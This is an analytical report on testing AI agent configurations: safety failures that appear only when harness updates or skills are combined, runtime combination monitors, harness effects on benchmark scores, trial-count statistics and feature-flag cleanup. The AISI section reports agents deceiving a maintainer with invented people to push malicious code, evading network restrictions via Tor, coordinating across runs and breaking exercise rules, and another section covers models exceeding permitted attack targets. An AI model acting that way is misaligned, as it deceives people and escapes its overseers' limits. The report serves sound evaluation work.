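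Skills and memory are more likely to overlap, because both can carry a procedure from one session into the next. An agent that remembers how it solved a task may gain nothing from a skill that explains the same method. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) varies the two together because an experiment that ignores memory can't show which of them caused an improvement. It also cites a benchmark of 87 tasks in which expert-written skills raised scores by 16.6 points on average but lowered them on 13 tasks.

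### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Some agents change their own harness as they work by saving lessons to memory, rewriting their prompts and adding skills or tools. These updates remain for later tasks. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* examines whether two updates that each pass a safety test alone can fail it when combined.

The paper's opening example is an agent with a rule that anyone on an authorised list may use the bank accounts in its memory. One update adds Bob to the list, and another adds an account to the memory. Bob can use the account only after both updates.

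Each test case consisted of a user's request and two updates to different parts of the harness. The researchers ran each case in four states: with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They kept the request, the model and everything else the same. A case was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three states and still did its task with either update alone. If the agent then broke a safety rule with both updates, the researchers examined its tool calls and their effects for evidence that the behaviour depended on the combination. If an unsafe run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0, every such failure has an interaction contrast of 1.

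None of the updates was an attack. Existing methods for self-improving agents generated them from ordinary tasks, except for each agent's new tool on Agent Security Bench, which the researchers took from the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Cases | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

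The rates differ largely because the benchmarks tested different things. The AgentDojo cases all use variants of one banking request, to calculate a refund, so an update is likely to be relevant to the task. They also involve only ten pairs of updates, each with the same new tool, so the 157 eligible cases amount to far fewer independent tests. On Agent Security Bench, ten agents work in fields such as law and medicine. The researchers tested updates generated from one task on the same agent's other tasks, where many were probably irrelevant. They had already discarded 61 of the 235 sets of updates because those sets failed an earlier check. On Agent-SafetyBench, two failures in 11 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

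The researchers say they wanted to show that such failures occur, not to estimate how common they are in deployed agents. But chance could produce some of these failures. If the agent does something unsafe in 1.5% of runs, whatever updates it has, then 1.5% of the eligible cases would fail in the fourth state without any interaction. That is the rate on Agent Security Bench. Chance could also explain the AgentDojo failures if unsafe runs are more common there, as they may be, since 443 of its 600 cases were excluded because of a problem in one of the first three states. The claim therefore depends on the researchers' examination of individual runs. Running each state several times would make it much stronger.

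All the experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. A stronger model might notice that an action is inappropriate, or it might make better use of two updates.

The researchers also tested updates in threes, which meant checking all eight combinations of the three updates being on or off. A triple was eligible only if the agent was safe and useful in the seven combinations with fewer than three updates on. With all three on, the agent failed for 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. Testing every update alone and in pairs would have missed all 18 failures.

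### Monitoring combinations while the agent runs

If an agent's memory, prompt and tools each have ten versions, there are 300 possible pairs and 1,000 possible triples of versions from different parts. An eleventh version of the tools adds another 120 combinations. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* proposes a monitor that checks combinations as they come up, instead of testing them all in advance.

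The monitor keeps a hypergraph in which each node is a version of a part of the harness and each edge joins parts that might interact. When an update arrives, the monitor looks at nearby nodes, proposes new edges and uses a small language model to discard the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor records which parts are in use. Once every part on an edge has been used in the same decision, the monitor runs a safety check before the action takes effect, and blocks the action if the check fails.

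| Method | Failures left, AgentDojo | Failures left, Agent-SafetyBench | Failures left, Agent Security Bench | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 22 | 2 | 19 | None |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80–140 seconds |
| Monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 seconds |

The monitor checked only 20% to 34% of actions but stopped almost as many failures as checking every action did. HarnessLens, an existing method that tests selected updates beforehand, added about as much time but left 14 failures in total.

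The safety check used the same definition of a violation that the benchmark used to count failures. The experiment therefore tests whether the monitor checks at the right moments, but not whether it could recognise unsafe behaviour that nobody has defined in advance, which a company would usually need it to do. The monitor also can't catch a combination that is missing from its hypergraph. Narrowing the search for new edges from three steps to two raised the number of failures left on AgentDojo from two to four. Widening it from three steps to four caught no more failures and raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48%.

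Blocking actions can also stop an agent from completing its task. With the monitor, the agents completed the task in 59% of the eligible AgentDojo cases. The comparison includes no completion rate for agents without a monitor, so the monitor's effect on task completion is unknown.

### Pairs of skills from a public registry

Wang and colleagues looked for risky combinations among skills that people can install. They used a scanner to search the text and code of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. Ten combinations of these capabilities counted as dangerous.

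By this measure, 869 of the 1,520 skills each contained a dangerous combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of these (22.25%) the two skills together completed a dangerous combination. Checking skills one at a time misses these pairs, which make up only 4% of all possible pairs among the 1,520 skills, but catches the roughly 82% that include at least one skill the scanner flags by itself.

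The scanner made many mistakes. For example, it could treat a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill has access to credentials. A pair can match several of the ten patterns, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. A human auditor checked 200 matches, 20 for each pattern, and confirmed 39 as real risks. After weighting by how common each pattern is, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all matches are real risks, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%.

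This estimate is fragile because the most common pattern, reading files plus sending data, carries 43% of the weight, and its rate comes from two upheld matches out of 20. Also, only one auditor judged the matches, and saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding. If the estimate is right, and if a pair's matches are usually all real or all false, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs are risky. Someone who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs. On average, the scanner would flag ten of those pairs, and about two would be real risks.

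The ten patterns can't reveal a danger that needs three skills, so they have no equivalent of the three-way failures in the harness experiments. Three of the patterns list three capabilities, but each contains a shorter pattern that is already forbidden. Any set of skills that matches a pattern therefore includes a single skill or a pair that already matches a pattern by itself.

### Does the combination cause the harm?

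A risky pair of skills does harm only if the model uses it. Wang and colleagues gave several models the same risky two-step request, along with pairs of skills whose capabilities covered both steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted both steps in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted only the first step in eight trials and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Six models from other companies answered without access to tools, and the number of trials in which they agreed to both steps ranged from one to nine out of nine.

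The control experiment in the previous section varied only the skills. The same six models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 12 with only one skill of a risky pair, in 11 with only the other, and in 11 with both.

The interaction contrast is (11 − 12 − 11 + 17)/18, or +28 percentage points. It is positive because each skill alone made the models more reluctant to agree, and adding the second hardly changed anything. It does not show that the combination was harmful, since the models agreed no more often with both skills than with either alone. With only 18 trials in each state, even a contrast of this size could be due to chance. In the harness experiments, a positive contrast did mean that the combination was worse, because the first three states were all safe.

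For this request and these models, the control undermines the claim that the combination makes a model misbehave, because the request alone was enough. A combination might still enable harm that was impossible before, but the control can't test this because these models had no tools. The Claude models did have tools, but these included Bash, which can carry out both steps without any skill. The skills gave those agents new text to read but no new abilities. A better test would use agents whose abilities come entirely from their skills.

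Willison describes a risk from an outsider's instructions, but here the user made the request. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials in which they hid the instructions in other text, and the models did not act on them in any of 27 attempts.

Wang and colleagues also propose a checker that runs whenever someone installs a skill. It combines the new skill's capabilities with those of the skills already installed and looks for new patterns. It blocks the installation if a new pattern is critical, gives a warning if it is less serious, and can list the pairs responsible. This takes less than a millisecond. But the checker relies on the same scanner, so most of its warnings would probably be false. Its main check also does not flag a new skill that adds another route to a danger already present in the set.

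### Two skills for the same job

Two skills can also interfere with each other without creating any new capability. For example, a developer who has a personal skill for writing release notes may join a project that comes with its own. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly one in four skills installed in public code projects is installed alongside another skill for the same job.

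They ran 312 pairs of such skills on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Each model did the same task with the project's skill alone, with the similar skill alone, with both, and with the project's skill plus an unrelated one. The last setup shows how much of any change comes from having any second skill.

| Added to the project's skill | Change in how often the model used the project's skill |
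|---|---|
| An unrelated skill | −5.9 points |
| A similar skill | −19.9 points |

The share of tasks completed did not fall, because either skill could do the job, but the way the agent did it got worse. In one case, the project's skill told the agent to save a note without committing changes to the code's version history. With the similar skill present, Haiku 4.5 completed the task but committed its work anyway, and didn't mention which skill it had used. Of the 113 runs in which the similar skill replaced the project's own, only 0.9% ended with a reply that named the skill used.

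Compliance with requirements found only in the project's skill fell by 5.6 points on average. The average is small partly because models often didn't follow these requirements even when the project's skill was the only one. When Haiku 4.5 opened the similar skill first, its compliance fell by 22.1 points. Opus 5 showed no such loss because it often read both skills. Yan and colleagues then added a rule that blocked the first attempt to open the similar skill. The models switched to the project's skill in 96% of these cases, and the loss disappeared.

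*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) gave the model the full text of both skills, so it didn't have to choose which to open. Models still dropped requirements, most of which did not conflict with anything in the other skill. Searching two skills for contradictory instructions would therefore miss most of these omissions.

### Tool-space interference

Tools can overlap in the same way as skills. In 2025, Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* named the problem of tools or agents that are reasonable separately but make a system less effective together. Its example is a team of agents that can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a browser, a command line or a dedicated tool server. If one agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and the agents can end up with conflicting information about which branch they are working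 on.

Microsoft examined 1,470 tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. It found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common name, "search", appeared on 32 servers. These collisions matter only if someone connects both servers to one agent. Even then, Claude Code avoids them by adding a distinguishing prefix to each tool's name, and OpenAI's development kit reports an error.

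Tools also share limited space, because their descriptions and results must all fit within the amount of text the model can read. Half of the tools that Microsoft tested returned 98 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), but one returned an average of 557,766. That is more than GPT-5's limit of 400,000, so turning on this tool could make the agent fail a task that it was handling well with its other tools.

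Microsoft also cited research in which large numbers of tools lowered performance by up to 85% for some models, but it expected newer models to be less affected. Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries suggest that they are. Letting an agent search for the tools it needs, instead of loading every tool's description at the start, raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 by 25 points, from 49% to 74%, and that of the newer Opus 4.5 by about nine, from 79.5% to 88.1%.

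Adding a few irrelevant tools has a smaller effect. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned correctly in 87.3% of cases with two extra tools, 88.0% with six and 80.7% with ten. It hardly ever chose an extra tool, so most of the additional mistakes must have been of other kinds. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) reports only a slight decline for three large open-weight models as the number of available tools grew.

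*Eta Given Delta* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy for GPT-5.3-Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro when the researchers removed the two of three tool servers that were less useful for the task. But each model had only 25 runs per state, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 points.

Very long lists of tools have larger effects. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a cloud provider with hundreds of tools for a single type of service. As tool descriptions took up more of the available space, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. Shortening a smaller list can also help. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), cutting a list of 15 tools to between three and seven suited to the task improved results on all eight models tested.

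Some of the steepest declines come from comparisons that change more than the number of tools. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 in those with seven, but scenarios with more tools are also likely to be harder in other ways. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measures several kinds of difficulty separately across 24 models. Models succeeded in about 40% of tasks where the main difficulty was a decoy tool or a tool with the same name as another, which were among the easiest tasks, but in only about 14% of tasks that required choosing among servers and combining several steps. Duplicate names therefore seem to be a smaller problem than long chains of tools.

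For recent large models, adding about ten irrelevant tools lowers scores by at most seven points, and sometimes by no measurable amount. Loading a large library all at once can lower scores further, though many agents no longer do this. According to Anthropic's *tool search* documentation, models choose tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded, and Anthropic's agent software now searches for tools by default. With search on, the model doesn't see a tool's full description until it looks for that tool. Whether the model ever sees two enabled tools together therefore depends on what the user asks.

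## What it takes to evaluate an agent's configurations

Several of the experiments above had only 9 to 25 runs in each state. One run is enough for a program that always does the same thing with the same settings and input, but an agent can act differently each time. The model usually picks its words partly at random, and one different word early on can lead it to call a different tool. Web pages and other tool results also change between runs. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one of every 1,000 runs, a single run has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault. If a company's customers start a million runs a day, about 1,000 of those runs would delete the wrong file.

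### How many trials one configuration needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that m independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^m. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^m = 0.05
m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/m          (when p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
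```

Under the rule of three, if m trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Wang and colleagues' models ignored hidden instructions in 27 attempts, but with so few attempts the true failure rate could still be about 10%. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the tester then needs about 1,700 more trials without a failure to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

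The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose the agent always fails on one request in every 1,000 and never on the others. A tester who runs 3,000 different requests has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. One who runs 30 requests 100 times each also runs 3,000 trials but has only a 3% chance of seeing a failure.

All this testing is for one configuration. An agent with 20 tools, each with its own on/off flag, has 1,048,576 configurations, and the smallest pairwise array contains only eight of them. At 3,000 trials per configuration, the array takes 24,000 trials and the full set about 3 billion. If a trial takes ten minutes, 100 machines could finish the array in under two days and the full set in about 600 years.

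If none of the 24,000 trials fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that all eight configurations have failure rates below 1 in 1,000, because a configuration with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% confidence no longer holds if the tester approves whichever configurations pass and rejects the others. If all eight fail once in 1,000 runs on average, there is about a one in three chance that at least one passes by luck. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 5,100 trials per configuration, or 41,000 in all.

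### Pooling trials that share a setting

Testers can save trials by counting each one towards several settings. In the pairwise construction described earlier, each flag is on in four of the eight configurations. With 750 trials per configuration, the tester has 3,000 trials with the web tool on and 3,000 with it off, and the same is true of the other 19 tools. So 6,000 trials are enough to test all 40 single settings, whereas testing each setting separately would take 120,000.

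A tester can also draw a new random configuration for every trial. Any pair of settings appears in about a quarter of the trials, and any three-way combination in about an eighth. With 24,000 trials, each of the 9,120 three-way combinations appears in about 3,000 of them. Running the same 24,000 trials on eight fixed configurations would miss some three-way combinations, since covering them all takes at least 16 configurations.

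| To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for | Trials, if none fails |
|---|---|
| One chosen configuration | 3,000 |
| Every single setting, averaged over the other flags | 6,000 |
| Every pair of settings, averaged over the other flags | 12,000 |
| Every three-way combination, averaged over the other flags | 24,000 |
| Each of eight pairwise configurations | 24,000 |
| Every configuration | 3 billion |

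An average over random trials can hide a leak that happens only in some configurations. Suppose no data leaks in 3,000 random trials with the file, web and message tools all on. If the leak also needs a fourth flag to be off, only half of those trials could have shown it, and the leak rate with that flag off could be as high as 1 in 500. If the leak needs two settings in addition to the three tools, the rate with both in place could be as high as 1 in 250. If it needs particular settings of all 20 flags, 24,000 random trials have only a 2% chance of including that configuration.

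Pooling therefore assumes that failures depend on few settings. If the flags' effects simply add up, no configuration can have more than twice the pooled failure rate. Every configuration has an opposite, with all the pooled flags reversed, and the two rates average to the pooled rate. Since neither rate can be below zero, neither can be more than double that average. NIST's counts of failure conditions support the assumption for ordinary software. There is much less evidence for agents, and the harness experiments found failures that occur only when three updates are combined.

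### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

A test result applies to the exact model, harness, tools and safeguards that the evaluator used, which we call the evaluated configuration. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs relative to people.

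ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down for later. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

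The harness also affects which model looks better. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, at 81.2% against 70.3%. The overview table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, and GPT-6.2 leads there with 100% against 97.72%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the model's predecessor, which OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize ran it with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

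| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points with the standard harness and 0.6 with the adapter, so the interaction contrast is −44.6 points. Much of this difference arises because scores near 100% have little room to rise. But a tester who used only the adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters, which is false for the standard harness.

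The adapter changes at least two settings at once, and their separate effects are unknown. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with both retained reasoning and compaction turned on, but it gives no score with only one of them on. The two may well interact, because retained reasoning makes the conversation longer, and without compaction the harness would start deleting old moves sooner.

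The Next Web's title *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 38.3% with much the same settings in OpenAI's test, so the newer model must account for a good part of the 99.9%. But comparing scores from different harnesses can give the model too much credit. ARC Prize's overview table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, a rise of 92 points, although the lower score comes from the official harness of the time and the higher one from the adapter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, a rise of about 55 points if that harness hadn't changed in between. ARC Prize's policy is to report the two harnesses separately and label each result, as its page on GPT-6 Astra does.

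OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it deploys in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different companies. Both approaches are reasonable, but a developer whose agent doesn't retain its reasoning can't expect the 100% score, and someone worried about what skilled users could do with GPT-6.2 Astra shouldn't rely on the 70.3% score.

### Safety tests and the settings people use

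Developers publish safety results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. These tests often use different configurations for different questions. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran all its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most use happens at those settings. It ran the capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound.

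Each choice makes sense for its own question, but the two sets of results do not describe the same agent. Someone who uses GPT-5.6 at maximum effort gets the measured capabilities, but the safety results come from a setting they aren't using. More reasoning might make the model more careful or help it find a way around a rule. To find out, the company would need to repeat the safety tests at maximum effort.

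An agent may also be tested with different safeguards and access levels from those customers get. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra's published cybersecurity results were obtained with a special level of access called Daybreak Blue, "not the default production configuration", so they may overstate what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. In that comparison, OpenAI mentions the missing safeguards only for the older model. If Astra had its safeguards on, they could account for some of the improvement. How to interpret the 0% also depends on the number of trials. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be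 up to about 3% after 100 trials, or 0.3% after 1,000.

Evaluators are sometimes wrong about which configuration they tested. Three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic describes four more serious cases, all in cybersecurity tests that one partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests.

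Users can choose from far more configurations than any system card could cover. Anthropic's hosted agents allow 256 combinations of built-in tools, and each combination can run with different prompts, skills and memory. Customers can compare their agent with the evaluated configuration only if the developer says which tools, harness, effort level and safeguards were used in the evaluation.

### The AISI test of July 2026

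In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a permissive configuration to measure the most the models could do. It gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and actions) turned off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

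| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

The clean record of the five other models is weak evidence for any one of them. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. The rule of three doesn't apply when one trial can change the next, so after each run a tester would have to reset everything the agents can reach, which is impossible if they can reach the open internet.

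AISI ran only one of the four combinations of internet access and classifiers. The agents could not have reached real people without internet access, but whether the classifiers would have stopped them is unknown. Other conditions may have mattered too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, though some agents with correct instructions also broke them. The agents also had no instruction against deceiving people, because AISI had not thought one necessary.

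AISI stresses that the public can't get these models in this configuration, which is a good reason not to apply the 9 in 43 figure to ordinary use. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. An invited customer who connects Mythos 5 to the internet may have a configuration fairly close to the one AISI tested.

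### Choosing which configurations to test

Testing only the default configuration takes the fewest trials, 3,000. The results reflect many people's experience, since users often leave settings alone, as most Claude Code users did with the reasoning effort. But evaluators learn very little from them about how the agent performs for anyone who adds a tool.

Testing the most popular configurations covers more users, but the untested ones can still account for most of the risk. Suppose ten configurations make up 90% of use and each has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the agent failed every time in the other 10%, the overall failure rate would be about 10%. A better method is to draw trials at random from real use, keeping each request with the configuration it ran under. Then 3,000 trials without a failure show that the average failure rate over all use is below 1 in 1,000, however the flags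 interact. This still gives rare configurations little protection, because one that makes up 1 in 10,000 runs has only a 26% chance of appearing in the sample.

An evaluator looking for the worst an agent could do might turn on every tool and turn off every safeguard. This gives the agent access to everything it could reach in any other configuration, so it suits a test of capability. But extra tools can distract an agent, so the measured failure rate isn't an upper bound for configurations with fewer tools. A higher setting doesn't always improve performance, either. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with none.

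A covering array suits an evaluator who doesn't know which flags interact. If each configuration passes 3,000 trials without a failure, every pair of settings has appeared in at least one configuration with a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The pair could still be dangerous in a configuration outside the array. In the array of eight configurations for 20 tools, one has every tool on and the other seven average about nine. A user with only the file, web and message tools has a configuration unlike any of these.

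If the evaluator already suspects a danger, testing for it directly is much more efficient. To test for the three-tool leak, the evaluator turns on only those three tools and puts an attacker's instructions on a web page. If the leak happens in at least 5% of such trials, 60 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it. Under ordinary use, it could take many thousands of trials, because few pages contain such instructions. The result applies only to that kind of attack, and this approach won't find dangers the evaluator hasn't thought of.

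These choices work better together than alone. With 24,000 trials, an evaluator could use 3,000 for a random sample of real use and 12,000 for random configurations, which gives every pair of settings about 3,000 trials. The other 9,000 would cover 15 suspected dangers with 600 trials each, enough to rule out failure rates above 0.5%. That seems better than running all 24,000 trials on the pairwise array, because hardly anyone uses the array's configurations.

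### Which results still apply after one flag changes

Suppose the developer adds a 21st tool behind a flag. The earlier results all still apply when the flag is off, as long as "off" hides the tool from the model completely. Once the flag is on, any of them might no longer apply. In ordinary software, code that never runs usually has no effect. But an agent's model receives the new tool's description at the start of every run, and this can change what it does even if it never calls the tool. If the agent searches for tools instead of loading them all, runs in which the search doesn't return the new tool should be much the same as before.

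The old trials are still useful because they cover the combinations with the new tool off. The evaluator needs about 6,000 more trials, with the tool on and the other flags set at random, to cover every pair of settings that includes the new tool being on. Starting again would take 12,000. The eight-run array can hold up to 35 flags, so adding the tool doesn't require a ninth run. The new flag is on in four of the eight configurations, so the evaluator has to repeat only those four.

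Measuring whether the new tool raises the failure rate takes many more trials. If the tool doubles the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 23,500 trials with the tool and another 23,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Turning off a tool can raise an agent's failure rate, even though it can't give the agent a new capability, because the agent may look for another way to reach its goal. In the AISI test, an agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Adding a safeguard can have the same effect, so the evaluator should repeat the tests for the behavior the safeguard is meant to prevent.

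A new model affects every configuration. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its tests. If later models cause fewer incidents in these tests, AISI will need to run some old models under the new controls to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models.

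## Removing, grouping and forbidding combinations

Testers need fewer trials if users have fewer configurations to choose from. A developer can reduce the number of configurations by deleting flags, offering only a few fixed sets of settings, or forbidding some combinations. If the flags fall into groups that don't affect each other, testers can also check all the groups in the same trials while users keep every choice.

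### Deleting flags

If users can set every flag freely, cutting 20 flags to 10 reduces the number of configurations from 1,048,576 to 1,024, few enough to test them all. The smallest pairwise array shrinks only from eight runs to six, so a team that tests only pairs saves little.

Some projects write a flag's planned removal into its definition, as Kubernetes does with AnyVolumeDataSource. Users can no longer choose that flag's setting three versions before its code is due to be removed. In a survey by Hoyos and colleagues, one developer said that every flag in the team's code has an expiry date. But 77% of respondents said they remove a flag once its feature is stable in production, which leaves the timing to somebody's judgement.

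Age alone is a poor guide to which flags to delete. Hoyos and colleagues examined 103 flags that had lasted more than 49 weeks and found that developers had meant 64% of them to be long-lived and 19% to be temporary. The purpose of the rest was unclear.

Another remedy is a one-in-one-out rule, under which developers must delete an old flag before they add a new one. Tërnava recommends it for projects that gain five or more flags a month, a threshold drawn from only two projects. The rule keeps the number of flags from growing but doesn't reduce it, so GitLab would stay at about 403. Developers may also delete whichever flag is easiest to remove and leave the ones most entangled with other code.

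Deleting a flag by hand is tedious, and companies have automated much of the work. Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020), in *Introducing Piranha*, describe a tool that the ride-hailing company Uber used to remove about 2,000 flags from its phone apps. Piranha needs the flag's name, its owner and the setting to keep. It then simplifies the code:

```
// before
if (flagIsOn("new-search")) {
  return newSearch(query);
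} else {
  return oldSearch(query);
}

// after, keeping the new search
return newSearch(query);
```

Piranha also deletes tests of the old behaviour and sends the change for approval to the flag's owner, who can reject it if the flag is still useful, for instance as an emergency switch. Uber's system ran Piranha every week on flags whose settings nobody had changed for a period such as eight weeks. InfoQ (2020) reports that 99.41% of Piranha's changes to Objective-C code passed the automated tests, but only 71.46% of its changes to Java code did. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) mentions a system that removes completed experiments automatically.

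Fixed rules like Piranha's work less well when a flag's code is spread across files. At the delivery company DoorDash, a flag's name, the function that looks it up and the if-statement that uses it are usually in three different files. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the company uses AI agents instead. One agent finds the flag's current value in production, and an engineer confirms it. A second agent edits the code, runs the tests and proposes the change.

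The engineer's check matters because the code can be misleading about which setting to keep. Programs often contain a default value to use when no stored value is available. If the default for `new-search` is off but the company has since turned it on for everyone, a tool that read only the code could delete the new search and bring back the old one.

Of the 50 most recent removals, engineers accepted 31 unchanged and 14 after minor revisions. In the other five, the agent missed part of a long chain of function calls and an engineer had to finish the removal. On average, a removal took 13.8 minutes, compared with an estimated one to two hours by hand, and cost $4.79. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the 50 changes, but that is still consistent with a bug rate of up to about 6%.

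At that price, removing all 1,659 flags that DoorDash considers stale would cost about $8,000. But the company has more than 56,000 flags, so this would remove only 3% of them, and its developers would add that many new ones in about three weeks. Automated deletion handles flags that nobody needs any more, and most of DoorDash's flags are presumably still in use or too new to count as stale.

### Offering a few profiles

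A team that needs all its flags can still stop users from combining them freely. Suppose a program offers its 20 flags only through five profiles, each of which fixes the setting of every flag. Five test runs then cover every configuration a user can have. Hewlett-Packard's printer firmware worked much like this.

The program can store the profile as a single setting with five values and work out each flag from it:

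```
profile = storedValue("profile");
newSearch = (profile == "standard" || profile == "full");
imagePreviews = (profile == "full");
```

With these five profiles, nobody can have image previews without the new search. A user who wants that combination has to persuade the developers to add a sixth profile. Each new profile adds only one test run, whereas adding one independent switch to the five profiles doubles the configurations to ten.

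Profiles also conflict with emergency switches, because an operator who turns off one faulty feature leaves its users in a configuration outside the five profiles. The team can prepare by also testing each profile with each of the 20 flags reversed in turn, which brings the total to at most 105 runs. Also testing every pair of reversed flags raises the total to at most 1,055.

The saving is larger for agents because each configuration needs many trials. At 3,000 trials each, five profiles take 15,000 trials, compared with 24,000 for the pairwise array and about 3 billion for every possible subset of 20 tools. Testing the profiles also covers exactly the configurations users have, provided that their prompts, skills and memory don't vary too much.

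### Testing separate groups together

Users can keep all 2^20 configurations if the flags fall into groups that don't affect each other. With five groups of four flags, 16 runs are enough:

```
         group 1  group 2  group 3  group 4  group 5
run 1     0000     0000     0000     0000     0000
run 2     0001     0001     0001     0001     0001
run 3     0010     0010     0010     0010     0010
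...
run 16    1111     1111     1111     1111     1111
```

Every group goes through all 16 of its states, and any shorter list would leave some out.

This list can miss bugs if the groups are in fact linked. In an earlier example, the program crashed when `new-search` was on, `trim-spaces` was off and the query began with a space. Suppose these two flags are the first flags of groups 1 and 2. They are either both on or both off in all 16 runs, so the crash never appears, although it depends on only two flags.

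Testers can greatly reduce this risk without adding runs by putting each group's 16 states in a different random order. Each flag is still on in eight runs. The tests miss the crash only if both flags are on in the same eight runs, which has a 1 in 12,870 chance. The shuffled list has at least a 97% chance of covering all 640 pairs of settings from different groups. Shuffling is less reliable for larger combinations. A failure that needs two particular settings in one group and two in another has a 27% chance of being missed.

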